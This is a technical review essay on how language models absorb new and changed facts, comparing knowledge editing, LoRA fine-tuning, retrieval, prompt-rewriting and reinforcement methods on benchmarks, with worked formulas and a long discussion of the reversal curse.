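Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a much larger test, described in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They compared successive snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the new and altered entries into 506,035 question-and-answer pairs, called WikiBigEdit. They then applied these in eight batches to five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Many of the entries aren't concept drift because they are old facts added to the database late, such as the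 doctoral advisor of the medieval mathematician Omar Khayyám. This made little difference for the models, which got 82 percent of the questions wrong before the updates.

ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits, which fits what 513 edits did to Llama in the other benchmark. WISE kept learning new facts for longer, but over the first 10,000 edits its accuracy fell to that of the unedited model. These editors date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may withstand more edits.

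Ordinary LoRA did better than any of them. It learned new facts well for about the first 100,000 updates, then declined to or below its starting level on questions about unrelated facts and on questions that join two facts. Thede and colleagues then tried merging, which blends the new correction with the earlier one after each batch, giving one of them a weight of 0.25. The merged models learned less at first, but after about 100,000 updates they were ahead of ordinary LoRA, and they lost little of what they had learned in earlier batches.

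Retrieval beat every method that changes weights, but took up to twice as long per answer. The system stored the question-answer pairs and put the two nearest pairs into the prompt. Its nearly perfect score on the original questions therefore shows only that the search can find a question it has already stored. Accuracy was 79 percent when the researchers reworded the questions, and 66 percent when they had a language model rewrite them in the voice of a pirate or a philosopher. Accuracy on the older batches also fell as the store grew, because the search had a larger number of similar entries to confuse.

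When a question required joining two facts, retrieval found both only 10 percent of the time. For example, one stored fact might say that the podcast got its name from the iPod, and another that Apple makes the iPod. A question about the maker of the product behind the word "podcast" never mentions the iPod, so the search has nothing to match with the second fact. Even when retrieval found both facts, the models did little better than they did with one.

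### Old entries in the document store

Every entry in the store that Liu and colleagues built has a date, and old entries remain true of their dates, but ordinary documents seldom show when they stop being valid. In *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when news is continually added to a store and nobody removes or corrects outdated entries. They collected 1,149 news articles confirming changes between November 2021 and April 2024, and added them in order to a retrieval system built on the open model Mixtral 8x7B. When the store held only the early articles, the system correctly answered 85 percent of questions about the state of the world at that time. After all the articles had been added, its accuracy on questions about that same period fell to 58 percent.

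Li and colleagues propose a remedy, ERASE, which updates the stored facts as each document arrives. A language model finds the stored facts most similar to the new article and classifies each as supported, contradicted or unaffected by it. If the article contradicts a fact, ERASE marks the fact as false from that date or rewrites it. For example, given an article about the death of Queen Elizabeth II, it would rewrite an entry that names her as Scotland's head of state. On the news questions and on invented conversations that state each change outright, Li and colleagues report gains over plain retrieval of 7 to 13 percentage points for Mixtral and 6 to 10 for Llama 3 8B. ERASE scored slightly lower, however, on conversation facts that had not changed. Accuracy on questions about the early state, asked after all the articles had arrived, rose from 58 to 65 percent. The model can also introduce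 mistakes when it rewrites stored facts, and later answers may rely on them.

ERASE did not help when new information implied a change without stating it. Li and colleagues tested this with a second set of conversations, in which Bob might mention a move from Microsoft to Google but not that Jane is no longer his coworker. On facts that changed once, Mixtral was right 21 percent of the time with plain retrieval, 20 percent with ERASE, and 43 percent with the whole conversation in the prompt. To correct the entry about Jane, ERASE first has to find it, and that entry doesn't look much like a sentence about Bob's new job.

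Newer models also struggle with unstated changes. In *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of outdated memories in assistants, Qwen3.5-27B scored 31.3 percent on such conflicts and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 22.4 percent. Most add-on memory systems scored below 10 percent. Models could often recognise that a memory was outdated when asked about it directly, but they still accepted requests that assumed it was current. An example would be a request for help planning lunch with Bob's colleagues at Microsoft.

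Models can still give outdated answers when the prompt contains both the old and new versions. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, tested models on conversations and logs in which a value changes while earlier versions stay visible. Even frontier reasoning models sometimes gave the old value. When open models did so, a probe on their internal vectors could still recover the new value, so the models had encoded the update but did not use it. Deleting a superseded document is therefore safer than adding a correction beneath it, at least where nobody needs to ask about the past.

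### A stored answer against a supplied document

Even when the document store is clean and the search finds the right page, the model may still answer from its weights. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a 2021 experiment that swapped a name in a passage found that models kept their stored answer 47 percent of the time, while a 2024 experiment that used fluent, coherent passages found that models followed the passage 96 percent of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier studies also disagree on whether facts that change over time are easier or harder to update through the prompt than fixed ones.

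Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, asked seven models to judge claims from sources such as the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes, several times each and without evidence. They counted a model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. Then they supplied accurate evidence. Where a model had been confidently wrong, it switched to the right verdict in only 25 to 44 percent of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3 switched in 41 percent of the cases in which it had been confident and in 67 percent of those in which its verdict had wavered. This is a problem when facts change, because a model is often very confident of an answer that was right until recently.

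Overconfidence does not fully explain the failures. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 60 percent of its confident, correct verdicts when the researchers supplied false evidence against them, though accurate evidence had corrected only 25 percent of its confident errors. A language model wrote the false evidence, which may have contradicted the truth more bluntly than a real article does. The claims were also contested, and a model can misread good evidence on such claims. The models accepted new information about news events after the cutoff more readily than they gave up confident errors, which makes ordinary drift somewhat less worrying than the figures of 25 to 44 percent suggest.

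The document's believability and the prompt's instructions also matter. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) established what each model believed, then gave it a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. When told to answer from the passage alone, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its beliefs. When told in another task to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was 89 percent accurate with agreeing passages, 72 percent with absurd contradictions and 34 percent with plausible ones. Repeating a passage in the prompt made models follow it more closely.

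A strong model will usually accept a document reporting a new prime minister, because the change is plausible even though it contradicts what the model learned in training. The model may be more likely to reject a true report of something very unlikely. If a system pushes the model to follow its documents regardless of their content, the model will also follow an outdated page that the search returned by mistake.

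### Six abilities in one benchmark

*RAG or Learning?* mainly tests whether a system can name the right person or figure for a given date. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which covers a wider range of uses. Its questions test six abilities and are drawn from news events, changes to open-source programming interfaces and the changing histories of individual users. The change of British prime minister in July 2024 can illustrate all six abilities.

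Acquisition is learning the new fact, that Keir Starmer took office. Temporal update is replacing the old belief, so that the model no longer gives Rishi Sunak as prime minister. Referential resolution is understanding an indirect mention, such as "the man who succeeded Sunak". Composition is joining the new fact to older knowledge, for instance to name the prime minister's constituency. Implicit relevance is bringing up the fact when a request depends on it but does not mention it, as when someone wants help addressing a letter to 10 Downing Street. Boundary awareness is recognising what the model has not learned, such as the result of an election held after its last update.

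ImprintBench found systematic failures in both retrieval-based and training-based methods. This agrees with the narrower experiments, in which models trained with LoRA could state new facts but not combine them, and retrieval missed facts that the question did not mention. An automatic pipeline builds the questions and can refresh them with new events, so researchers can keep testing each new model on changes after its cutoff.

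## Repeated change: monthly Wikipedia revisions and six years of company filings

A deployed model needs many updates, and each one builds on the last. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of making a sequence of updates, all starting from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. After each update, the researchers test the model on material from every stage, including stages it has not reached yet. One sequence consists of facts that changed on Wikipedia over a single winter. In another, the model predicts share prices from annual reports, and the signs that a price will rise may differ from year to year.

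### What a method carries from one stage to the next

Two of the methods leave the weights unchanged and carry text forward. One is GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which runs the current prompt on a few training questions. A language model then uses the answers, the reasoning and any feedback to identify errors and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those questions, the system tests it on a validation set, a separate group of questions used to choose between prompts. Any prompt that does best on at least one validation question can be the starting point for a later rewrite, and the system finally selects the prompt with the highest average score. On six tasks whose correct answers did not change over time, GEPA with Qwen3-8B beat reinforcement learning by 6 percent on average and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts.

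*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a method that keeps a "playbook" of short entries, each with a count of how often it helped or harmed. ACE changes entries individually because rewriting the whole playbook is risky. In one of the paper's tests, a model that rewrote all its notes at every step cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step. Its accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it had reached without notes.

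Two methods use supervised training and carry the updated weights from one stage to the next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains all the weights on the correct answers. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) trains the model to match a teacher's probabilities. In the original version, from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is the same model with a worked answer in its prompt. Here the teacher is the model from the end of the previous stage. The description doesn't specify whether this teacher still has the correct answer in its prompt. If it doesn't, it has no information about the new stage, and training the model to match it works against the update.

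Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it rewards the model for its own attempts and never shows it the correct text. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each question several times, here eight, and a checker gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the simplest version, the training signal for that answer is its reward minus the group's average:

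$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j$$

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets a signal of $+0.75$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25$, so training makes the right answer more likely. If all eight are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This seriously limits how well the method can teach new facts, because a model can't be rewarded for a name it never produces.

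The other reinforcement method is harder to identify. The study calls it SDPO, expands the name as "sequential DPO", and cites Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. In their paper, SDPO stands for self-distillation policy optimization. A model attempts a question and receives feedback, such as an error message. The same model, now with the feedback in its prompt, then serves as the teacher for the original attempt. This method does not use pairs of answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does. It takes a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$ and minimises

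$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(y^+) - \Delta(y^-)\big]\Big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability, relative to the reference, faster than the rejected one. The study's appendix describes such a pairwise objective, with the model's own high-scoring answers as preferred and its low-scoring answers as rejected, so the researchers probably ran a form of DPO. But their discussion groups SDPO with the distillation methods, and the study's SDPO results provide little evidence about the method of Hübotter and colleagues.

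The last two methods compress context. Cartridges trains a small block of stored vectors on a set of documents and loads it before each question. In-place TTT (test-time training) adjusts some weights while reading an input and then resets them.

### Backward and forward transfer

To compare such different methods, the researchers fill in a table of accuracies. $R_{i,j}$ is the model's accuracy on the test for stage $j$ after update $i$, and row 0 is the model before any update. With $K$ stages, backward transfer (BWT) and forward transfer (FWT) are

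$$\text{BWT} = \frac{(R_{K,1}-R_{1,1}) + \dots + (R_{K,K-1}-R_{K-1,K-1})}{K-1}$$

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{(R_{1,2}-R_{0,2}) + \dots + (R_{K-1,K}-R_{0,K})}{K-1}$$

Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier test with the score just after the model trained for it. Forward transfer measures how much earlier updates have helped with a stage before the model trains on it. An invented example with three stages, in percent:

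| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After update 1 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| After update 2 | 50 | 70 | 24 |
| After update 3 | 45 | 60 | 65 |

$$\text{BWT} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(45-60)+(60-70)\big] = -12.5, \qquad \text{FWT} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(30-20)+(24-20)\big] = 7$$

This model lost 12.5 points on old material and started new stages 7 points ahead of the unmodified model. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced both measures, but it calculated forward transfer, the head start on new material, against a network with random weights. A trained language model can already do a good deal, so the unmodified model is the better comparison.

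Neither number is easy to interpret alone. A method that never changes the model has a backward transfer of zero, which looks like perfect retention. Under concept drift, a negative value can be correct, because old tests still expect answers that the model should have replaced. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Retain or to Adapt?* that putting retention first can slow adaptation when the environment keeps changing.

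In the first experiment, which involved no drift, the model learned to call software tools, then to answer numerical questions about company accounts, then to answer biology questions, with 500 examples for each task. GEPA gained almost 40 points on the accounting questions but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting values.

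GEPA's drop can't come from lost knowledge, because the weights never changed. The instructions rewritten for biology had replaced the ones that helped with accounting, and keeping one prompt per task would have avoided this. Answer format probably contributed too, since each task required its own format and a correct answer in the wrong one scored zero. The researchers also carried forward whichever version of the model did best on the current task, apparently judged by the same questions used for the reported scores. This tends to inflate each $R_{i,i}$ and make the later drop look larger.

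### Four snapshots of Wikipedia

For the second experiment, the researchers used copies of Wikipedia from November 20 and December 1, 2025, and January 1 and February 1, 2026, all later than Qwen3-8B's training data. They wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and picked out the facts whose object changed between consecutive copies. This gave three updates, each with 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. Another 50 facts that stayed the same in all four copies serve as a check and never appear in the fine-tuning data.

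*TemporalWiki* (2022) had already used the differences between Wikipedia snapshots, and found that training on the differences alone worked about as well as training on a whole new snapshot. The 2026 researchers write that *TemporalWiki* did not test unchanged knowledge, although its own summary lists retention among the things it tracks.

The scores count shared words. If an answer has $N_{\text{pred}}$ words, the correct answer has $N_{\text{gold}}$, and they share $S$, then

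$$P = \frac{S}{N_{\text{pred}}}, \qquad R = \frac{S}{N_{\text{gold}}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An answer with an $F_1$ of at least 0.5 counts as a hit. If the right answer is "Keir Starmer", then "Starmer" is a hit with an $F_1$ of 0.67, but so is the wrong answer "Keir Smith", with 0.5. The model answers each question eight times, and the study reports the share of hits, which it labels F1.

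GEPA did best on changed facts, scoring 0.18 after the first update and 0.24 after the third, but it still got about three in four wrong. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The researchers explain that GEPA selects prompts only by their score on changed facts, so it can choose a rewrite that harms performance on unchanged ones. ACE had smaller gains and losses. As with the accounting questions, deleting the new text from the prompt would undo the damage.

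Self-distillation did worse. SDFT learned little, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15, a loss of seven or eight facts out of 50. SDPO's score on unchanged facts also fell, but by less. The researchers think self-distillation corrupts unchanged facts by blending new facts with the model's earlier beliefs. This explanation is surprising, because matching an earlier copy of the model should protect unchanged facts. The learning rate may matter more. The researchers set it three times higher for SDFT than for SFT, which probably moved the weights further.

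GRPO kept the better balance. It scored an average of 1.6 points above the unmodified model on changed facts, with a peak of 6.2 points after the second update, and its score on unchanged facts didn't fall. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar contrast in a model that handles images as well as text. On MMMU, a broad test of college subjects with pictures, its score fell from 52.1 to 40.1 percent after supervised fine-tuning on new tasks, but rose to 54.2 after reinforcement learning. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that most of the evidence for this advantage comes from outdated or overly uniform benchmarks.

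It is doubtful that GRPO taught the model any new facts. It can only strengthen answers that the model already gives some of the time, and a model with no information about who won an election in January 2026 will seldom guess the name. Many of the "changes" were probably old facts that an editor had added or reworded. For one test item, the "twinned administrative body" of São Paulo, the expected answer is "Buenos Aires". São Paulo has many sister cities, so a model could have learned this one in its original training and still answer with another. Training that makes such answers more likely would raise the score without adding new facts to the weights. It would also do little harm elsewhere, because questions that the model always gets wrong don't change the weights.

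A more basic problem with the test is that the fine-tuned models may never have seen the facts they were tested on. The study lists the 500 training changes and the 50 test changes as separate sets. If the sets don't overlap, the models had no chance to learn the test facts, since training on facts about other people doesn't teach a model who the new mayor of a particular town is. GEPA may have had an advantage because the facts used to choose its prompts may have been the same ones used to score it.

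### The cleaner version of the test

The appendix describes a second version, TempWiki-Easy, which removes much of this noise. The researchers kept only relations with a single, checkable answer, had a language model discard cosmetic edits, and wrote new questions. They also gave partial credit for partly correct answers instead of rounding each score to right or wrong.

The damage to unchanged facts then mostly disappeared. SDFT's score on them stayed at the unmodified model's level, and SDPO's fell slightly. SFT and SDFT did not learn the changed facts. On the last update, SDPO and GRPO both scored about 0.22, compared with 0.17 for the unmodified model.

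This removes most of the support for the claim that self-distillation corrupts what a model knows. The sharp fall in the main experiment came from a set full of reformatted names and reshuffled lists, and training on those may have taught the model odd ways of answering. But the researchers changed the facts, the questions and the scoring together, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. The five-point gains are also small and come from a single run. If the test sets kept their size, the gains were measured on about 50 facts, so a few lucky answers would be enough to produce them.

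### Share prices after annual reports

The third experiment tests drift in a task, where no single fact needs replacing. American listed companies file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The model reads the full report, typically 10,000 to 13,000 tokens, and predicts "up" or "down" for the share price over the following 30 days. It trains on about 500 reports from each year, in order from 2015 to 2020, and is tested on 50 others from each year.

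A confident passage about expansion might come before a rise in the share price in one year and a fall in another. In the notation of concept drift, $P_t(Y \mid X)$ changes while the wording of the reports stays much the same. In the extreme case, the American stock market lost about a third of its value between February 19 and March 23, 2020, just after many companies had filed. A model that had learned what good news looks like from the reports of 2015 to 2019 would have been wrong about most of those companies.

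After each year of training, the researchers averaged accuracy over the years up to that point and, separately, over the years still to come. The ranking from the Wikipedia experiment turned over:

| Method | Changed facts | Unchanged facts | Share prices in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | highest score | declined | got worse |
| ACE | smaller gain | declined slightly | got worse |
| SDFT | learned little | declined most | rose to about 62% |
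| SDPO | learned little | declined | held up |
| GRPO | small gain | held | got worse |
| Cartridges | no gain on average | held | 55 to 58% |

SFT stayed near chance. The researchers attribute GRPO's drop to the reward. If a share price rises for reasons unrelated to the report, GRPO still strengthens the answer "up", and across 500 such reports it mostly reinforces lucky guesses. GEPA filled its prompt with general advice on reading accounts that was not specific to the period. ACE did better on past years but not on future ones, which suggests its playbook recorded what had happened in particular years.

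The researchers also used the predictions to run a simulated portfolio that buys a company's shares after "up" and bets against them after "down". A simple rule of reading only seven of the report's sections would have made money before the pandemic, but prompts rewritten by GEPA lowered the profit. If the researchers chose the seven sections after seeing the results, the rule's success is weak evidence of a usable signal.

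### Do the gains exceed noise?

The unmodified model scores around 50 percent, the same as random guessing, so the evidence of improvement depends on whether 62 percent is clearly better. The sequence ends in 2020, so the last score for "future" years comes from the 2020 reports alone. With 50 test reports, 62 percent is 31 correct answers, and random guessing gets 31 or more right about 6 percent of the time. Across eight independent rounds of guessing, at least one would score that high about 39 percent of the time. The usual margin of error for 50 reports is 14 points either way.

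Cartridges has the steadier record, with 55 to 58 percent accuracy for both past and future years. Over all six years, or 300 test reports, the margin of error is about 6 points, so a result near 58 percent would be hard to attribute to luck. But the training recipe, as described, uses questions that a model writes about the text of the reports and includes no share prices, so the method is unlikely to have learned what predicts a rise. It may have made the model answer "up" more often, which would raise accuracy if more than half of the prices rose. A baseline that always answers "up" would test this explanation, but the comparison doesn't include one.

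In-place TTT shows how large the noise can be. Its accuracy ranged from 34.5 to 51.5 percent, though it stayed close to the unmodified model's.

To demonstrate drift, the researchers would first need to find a signal that works in one year and then show that it fails in the next. Chance-level scores can't show drift, because they look the same whether the signal keeps changing or was never in the text. The label also makes a signal harder to find, because it is the share's raw return, much of which follows the whole market, and one company's report cannot predict the market. Labeling whether the share beat the market would be a fairer test of how well a model reads the report.

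### One small model, trained briefly

The researchers warn against reading their results as a definitive ranking, and the training recipe is another reason for caution. Each fine-tuning stage was a single pass over 500 examples, about 16 steps, at learning rates chosen to keep the model from collapsing. A model trained on a new fact once, in one wording, is unlikely to retain it. Liu and colleagues used LoRA to train another model of 8 billion weights, which scored 71 percent on new single-date facts. Shenfeld and colleagues reached 89 percent on facts about 2025 disasters with their original version of SDFT, against 80 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. The low scores on Wikipedia are therefore due more to this recipe than to the limits of training.

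The test of prompt-based methods was not fair either. GEPA and ACE write general instructions that are placed before every question, which is a poor way to store 500 separate facts. Retrieval would supply only the fact each question needs, and it was the strongest simple method in the comparisons by Liu and colleagues and by Thede and colleagues. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* does not test retrieval, so its conclusion that prompt-based methods are insufficient applies only to rewritten instructions.

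Model size also matters. In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, self-distillation lagged behind ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights but beat it by seven points in one with 14 billion. The 2026 study used a larger model in only one experiment, in which an agent operates web applications such as Gmail. Each task in a chain depends on the last, such as creating a label, renaming it, and then applying it to a certain email. With an ACE playbook, Qwen3-32B completed 46.5 percent of three-step chains, up from 32.4 percent. Qwen3-8B completed none without training and 40 percent after fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful runs. The playbook probably helped because renaming a label works the same way in every chain. But the researchers built it from 25 to 30 chains without setting any aside for testing, so some of its advice may have come from the test tasks. Nearly every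 attempt at a ten-step chain failed, whichever method they used.

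## The same statements in the prompt and in the training data

When Liu and colleagues compared LoRA with retrieval, a search chose which entries reached the prompt, so a wrong answer could come from the search or from the model. A fairer comparison supplies the same text in the prompt and in fine-tuning, and uses facts that are new to the model. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They either put a whole set of documents in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the set and asked the same questions without the documents. They took the most probable of a few candidate answers, according to the model, as its choice, so it did not have to write an answer.

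They used four sets of invented facts:

- The celebrity set has 3,600 short examples about people such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". For some people the name always comes before the description, while for others separate examples give both orders. The test gives the description of someone whose name always came before it, and the model has to pick that name out of four.
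- The comparison set has a hundred statements about made-up things, for example that femp are more dangerous than glon. The model must then decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.
- The syllogism set has 69 examples. One gives the premises that all glon are yomp and that all troff are glon, and the model must pick the conclusion, that all troff are yomp, from six statements.
- The hierarchy has 110 categories of animals and objects, each with its own properties and those it inherits. It copies part of the real world, in which dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, but nonsense words replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Its 2,200 documents look roughly like short encyclopedia articles. Test questions reword a stated fact, reverse it or combine two of them. The hardest concern a category for which the documents give only the parent category.

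### The reversal curse

On the celebrity set, the model chose the right name nearly every time when the documents were in the prompt and almost never after fine-tuning. Random choice among four names would be right a quarter of the time, so the fine-tuned model did worse than guessing. It had learned to prefer names that came after a description in its training text, whatever the description was.

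Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had discovered and named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, with 30 people for each order and 30 wordings of each statement, and then asked new questions in both directions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest model, which has 175 billion weights.

| Order of the statement | Trained in, asked in the same order | Trained in, asked in reverse | In the prompt, asked in reverse |
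|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

When tested in the reverse direction, from description to name, the models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. This held in twelve training runs across four model sizes. Training on a larger set of 40,000 documents did not help, and neither did adding examples about other people in both orders.

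GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79 percent of the questions, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer for Tom Cruise's mother. Given the parent, it named the child only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers kept only the pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in one direction. OpenAI may also have trained the model not to discuss private individuals, although the Llama 1 models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

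Well-known facts usually appear in both orders somewhere on the web, which hides the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains why the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. A few names occur very often and most occur rarely (Zipf's law), so many facts appear in only one order. The paper proposes also training on the text with its word order reversed.

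Word order in the new documents therefore matters when someone updates a model. People usually start from the office and ask who holds it. If the new documents always put the name first, as in "Keir Starmer is the prime minister", they prepare the model for questions about Starmer but do little for questions about the office.

Some statements have no valid reverse. For example, "Daphne is a director" does not imply that a director is Daphne. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines reversal through the inverse relation, so the reverse of "Alice's husband is Bob" is "Bob's wife is Alice".

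### Why training works in one direction

Take one of the invented facts, that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". Leaving out the average over tokens, the training loss on this sentence has three parts:

$$L = -\log p(\text{name}) - \log p(\text{composed} \mid \text{name}) - \log p(\text{title} \mid \text{name, composed})$$

The last part falls when the title becomes more probable after the name. The probability of the name appears only in the first part, where nothing comes before it, so training makes "Uriah Hawthorne" a more likely way to start a sentence. No part depends on how probable the name is after the title.

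The forward direction does contain the information needed for the reverse. Suppose there are 100 composers with one piece each, all equally common. After training, each name gives its own title a probability of 0.97 and spreads the other 0.03 evenly over the remaining 99 titles. Each title then has an overall probability of 0.01, and by Bayes' rule

$$p(\text{name} \mid \text{title}) = \frac{p(\text{title} \mid \text{name})\;p(\text{name})}{p(\text{title})} = \frac{0.97 \times 0.01}{0.01} = 0.97$$

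The model does not carry out this calculation. To answer "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?", it runs the title through its weights, and training never adjusted what those weights predict after the title. If the model has learned only that the answer is one of the hundred names, it gives the right one a probability of about 0.01. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes the model's representation of A to include B, but that nothing in this training requires a change to the representation of B. They note that models can also recall facts edited with ROME in only one direction.

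In a prompt, the question comes after the statement, so the name and the title are both among the earlier tokens. Attention can find the title in the statement and copy the name beside it, regardless of which comes first.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the failure to the way a model represents people and things. They trained small transformers, the standard design for language models, on invented facts. When each entity was a single vector instead of a name, models that had seen many facts in both directions could reverse others they had seen in only one. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. When each entity had a two-token name, accuracy on reversals was 0.0 percent. A transformer can therefore learn to reverse facts, but it has trouble connecting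 names to the things they stand for.

Wang and Sun propose two causes. One is inconsistency. A model reads "Mary Stone" in its early layers and produces "Mary Stone" as an answer in its late layers, and nothing forces the two representations to match. After training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", the model may not connect the Mary Stone it learned to predict with the one in the question "Who is Mary Stone's husband?". The other cause is entanglement. Suppose a layer builds the vectors $a$ and $b$ for two people from the activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $a$ by

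$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha^{\top}\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

The second term is interference from the other person. It is large when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ overlap, as they might for people with similar names.

To test this, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts an entity's vector instead of the words of its name, and it learned to reverse facts. It did worse with more layers and when more entities shared a first or last name, as the entanglement account predicts. Adding a layer that stores each name almost separately improved it. But they had to build in where each entity's vector would be, which nobody could do for ordinary text.

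Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, partly overcame the reversal curse without changing the model's design. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on facts about 100 invented couples, plus statements that contain no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The model then answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, up from almost none without the added statements. It got nearly all of them right when each name was a single token, but only about 10 percent when each name had three tokens, which again suggests that names are part of the problem. Ma and colleagues also prove, for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions, that training in one direction leaves all the candidate names with equal scores when the question is reversed.

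Another way to teach reversal is to hide words in the training text and have the model fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, reached 86 percent on the celebrity reversals this way with BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions. When they never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy dropped to 0 percent. The model's representation of a fact was no closer to that of its reverse than one would expect if it stored the two separately. If it does, an update has to change both entries when the fact changes.

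### Facts that belong together

The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller on the other sets that Lampinen and colleagues tested than on the celebrities, though it was still clear on the nonsense comparisons. The made-up words may make a long prompt harder to use, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also considerably lowered accuracy with the prompt.

Fine-tuning on the premises gave better-than-chance results on syllogisms, perhaps because word association is enough to solve some of them. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without any deduction. With the premises in the prompt, the model did much better, including on forms where association leads to the wrong conclusion.

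In the hierarchy, the prompt was somewhat better for reworded facts and had a larger lead on reversals and two-step deductions, but fine-tuning did manage some reversals. In the real-world version, for example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles might be unable to reverse that statement directly, but the documents also mention that eagles have wings, which suggests that they are birds. Fine-tuning's complete failure on celebrities may therefore apply mainly to isolated facts. News about a country's new prime minister comes with a party, a cabinet and a predecessor, which give a model other ways to reach the answer.

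Questions about a category with only one stated fact remained hard whether the facts were in the training data or the prompt, and the prompt barely helped. If the model knows only that a gruds is a kind of abmes, it has to derive everything else about gruds from what it knows about abmes. Part of this weakness may come from the experiment's design. Long prompts caused interference, so the researchers put a random eighth of the hierarchy's documents in the prompt and relied on repetition to cover the facts. A fact stated in five documents would be missing from about half of such samples, and the documents repeat little about a category with one stated fact.

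Model size also matters. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat the prompt on some questions, including the syllogisms in the hierarchy. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that if all the material fits in the context and the model retains it, fine-tuning can beat the prompt by no more than the model loses by using its context badly. A win for fine-tuning under those conditions is therefore evidence that the model uses its context badly. That inference is less certain here because the documents were sampled, so some of the missing answers may never have been in the prompt.

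Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in which the model had to learn a new procedure instead of new facts, which is closer to learning a changed rule. They invented an operation on formulas that resembles taking a derivative but follows different rules. It turns $3x^2$ into $5x^4$, because the new coefficient is $3+2$ and the new exponent is $2+2$. With only a few worked examples, putting them in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding more examples barely changed the prompt results but steadily improved fine-tuning.

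### Joining two trained-in facts

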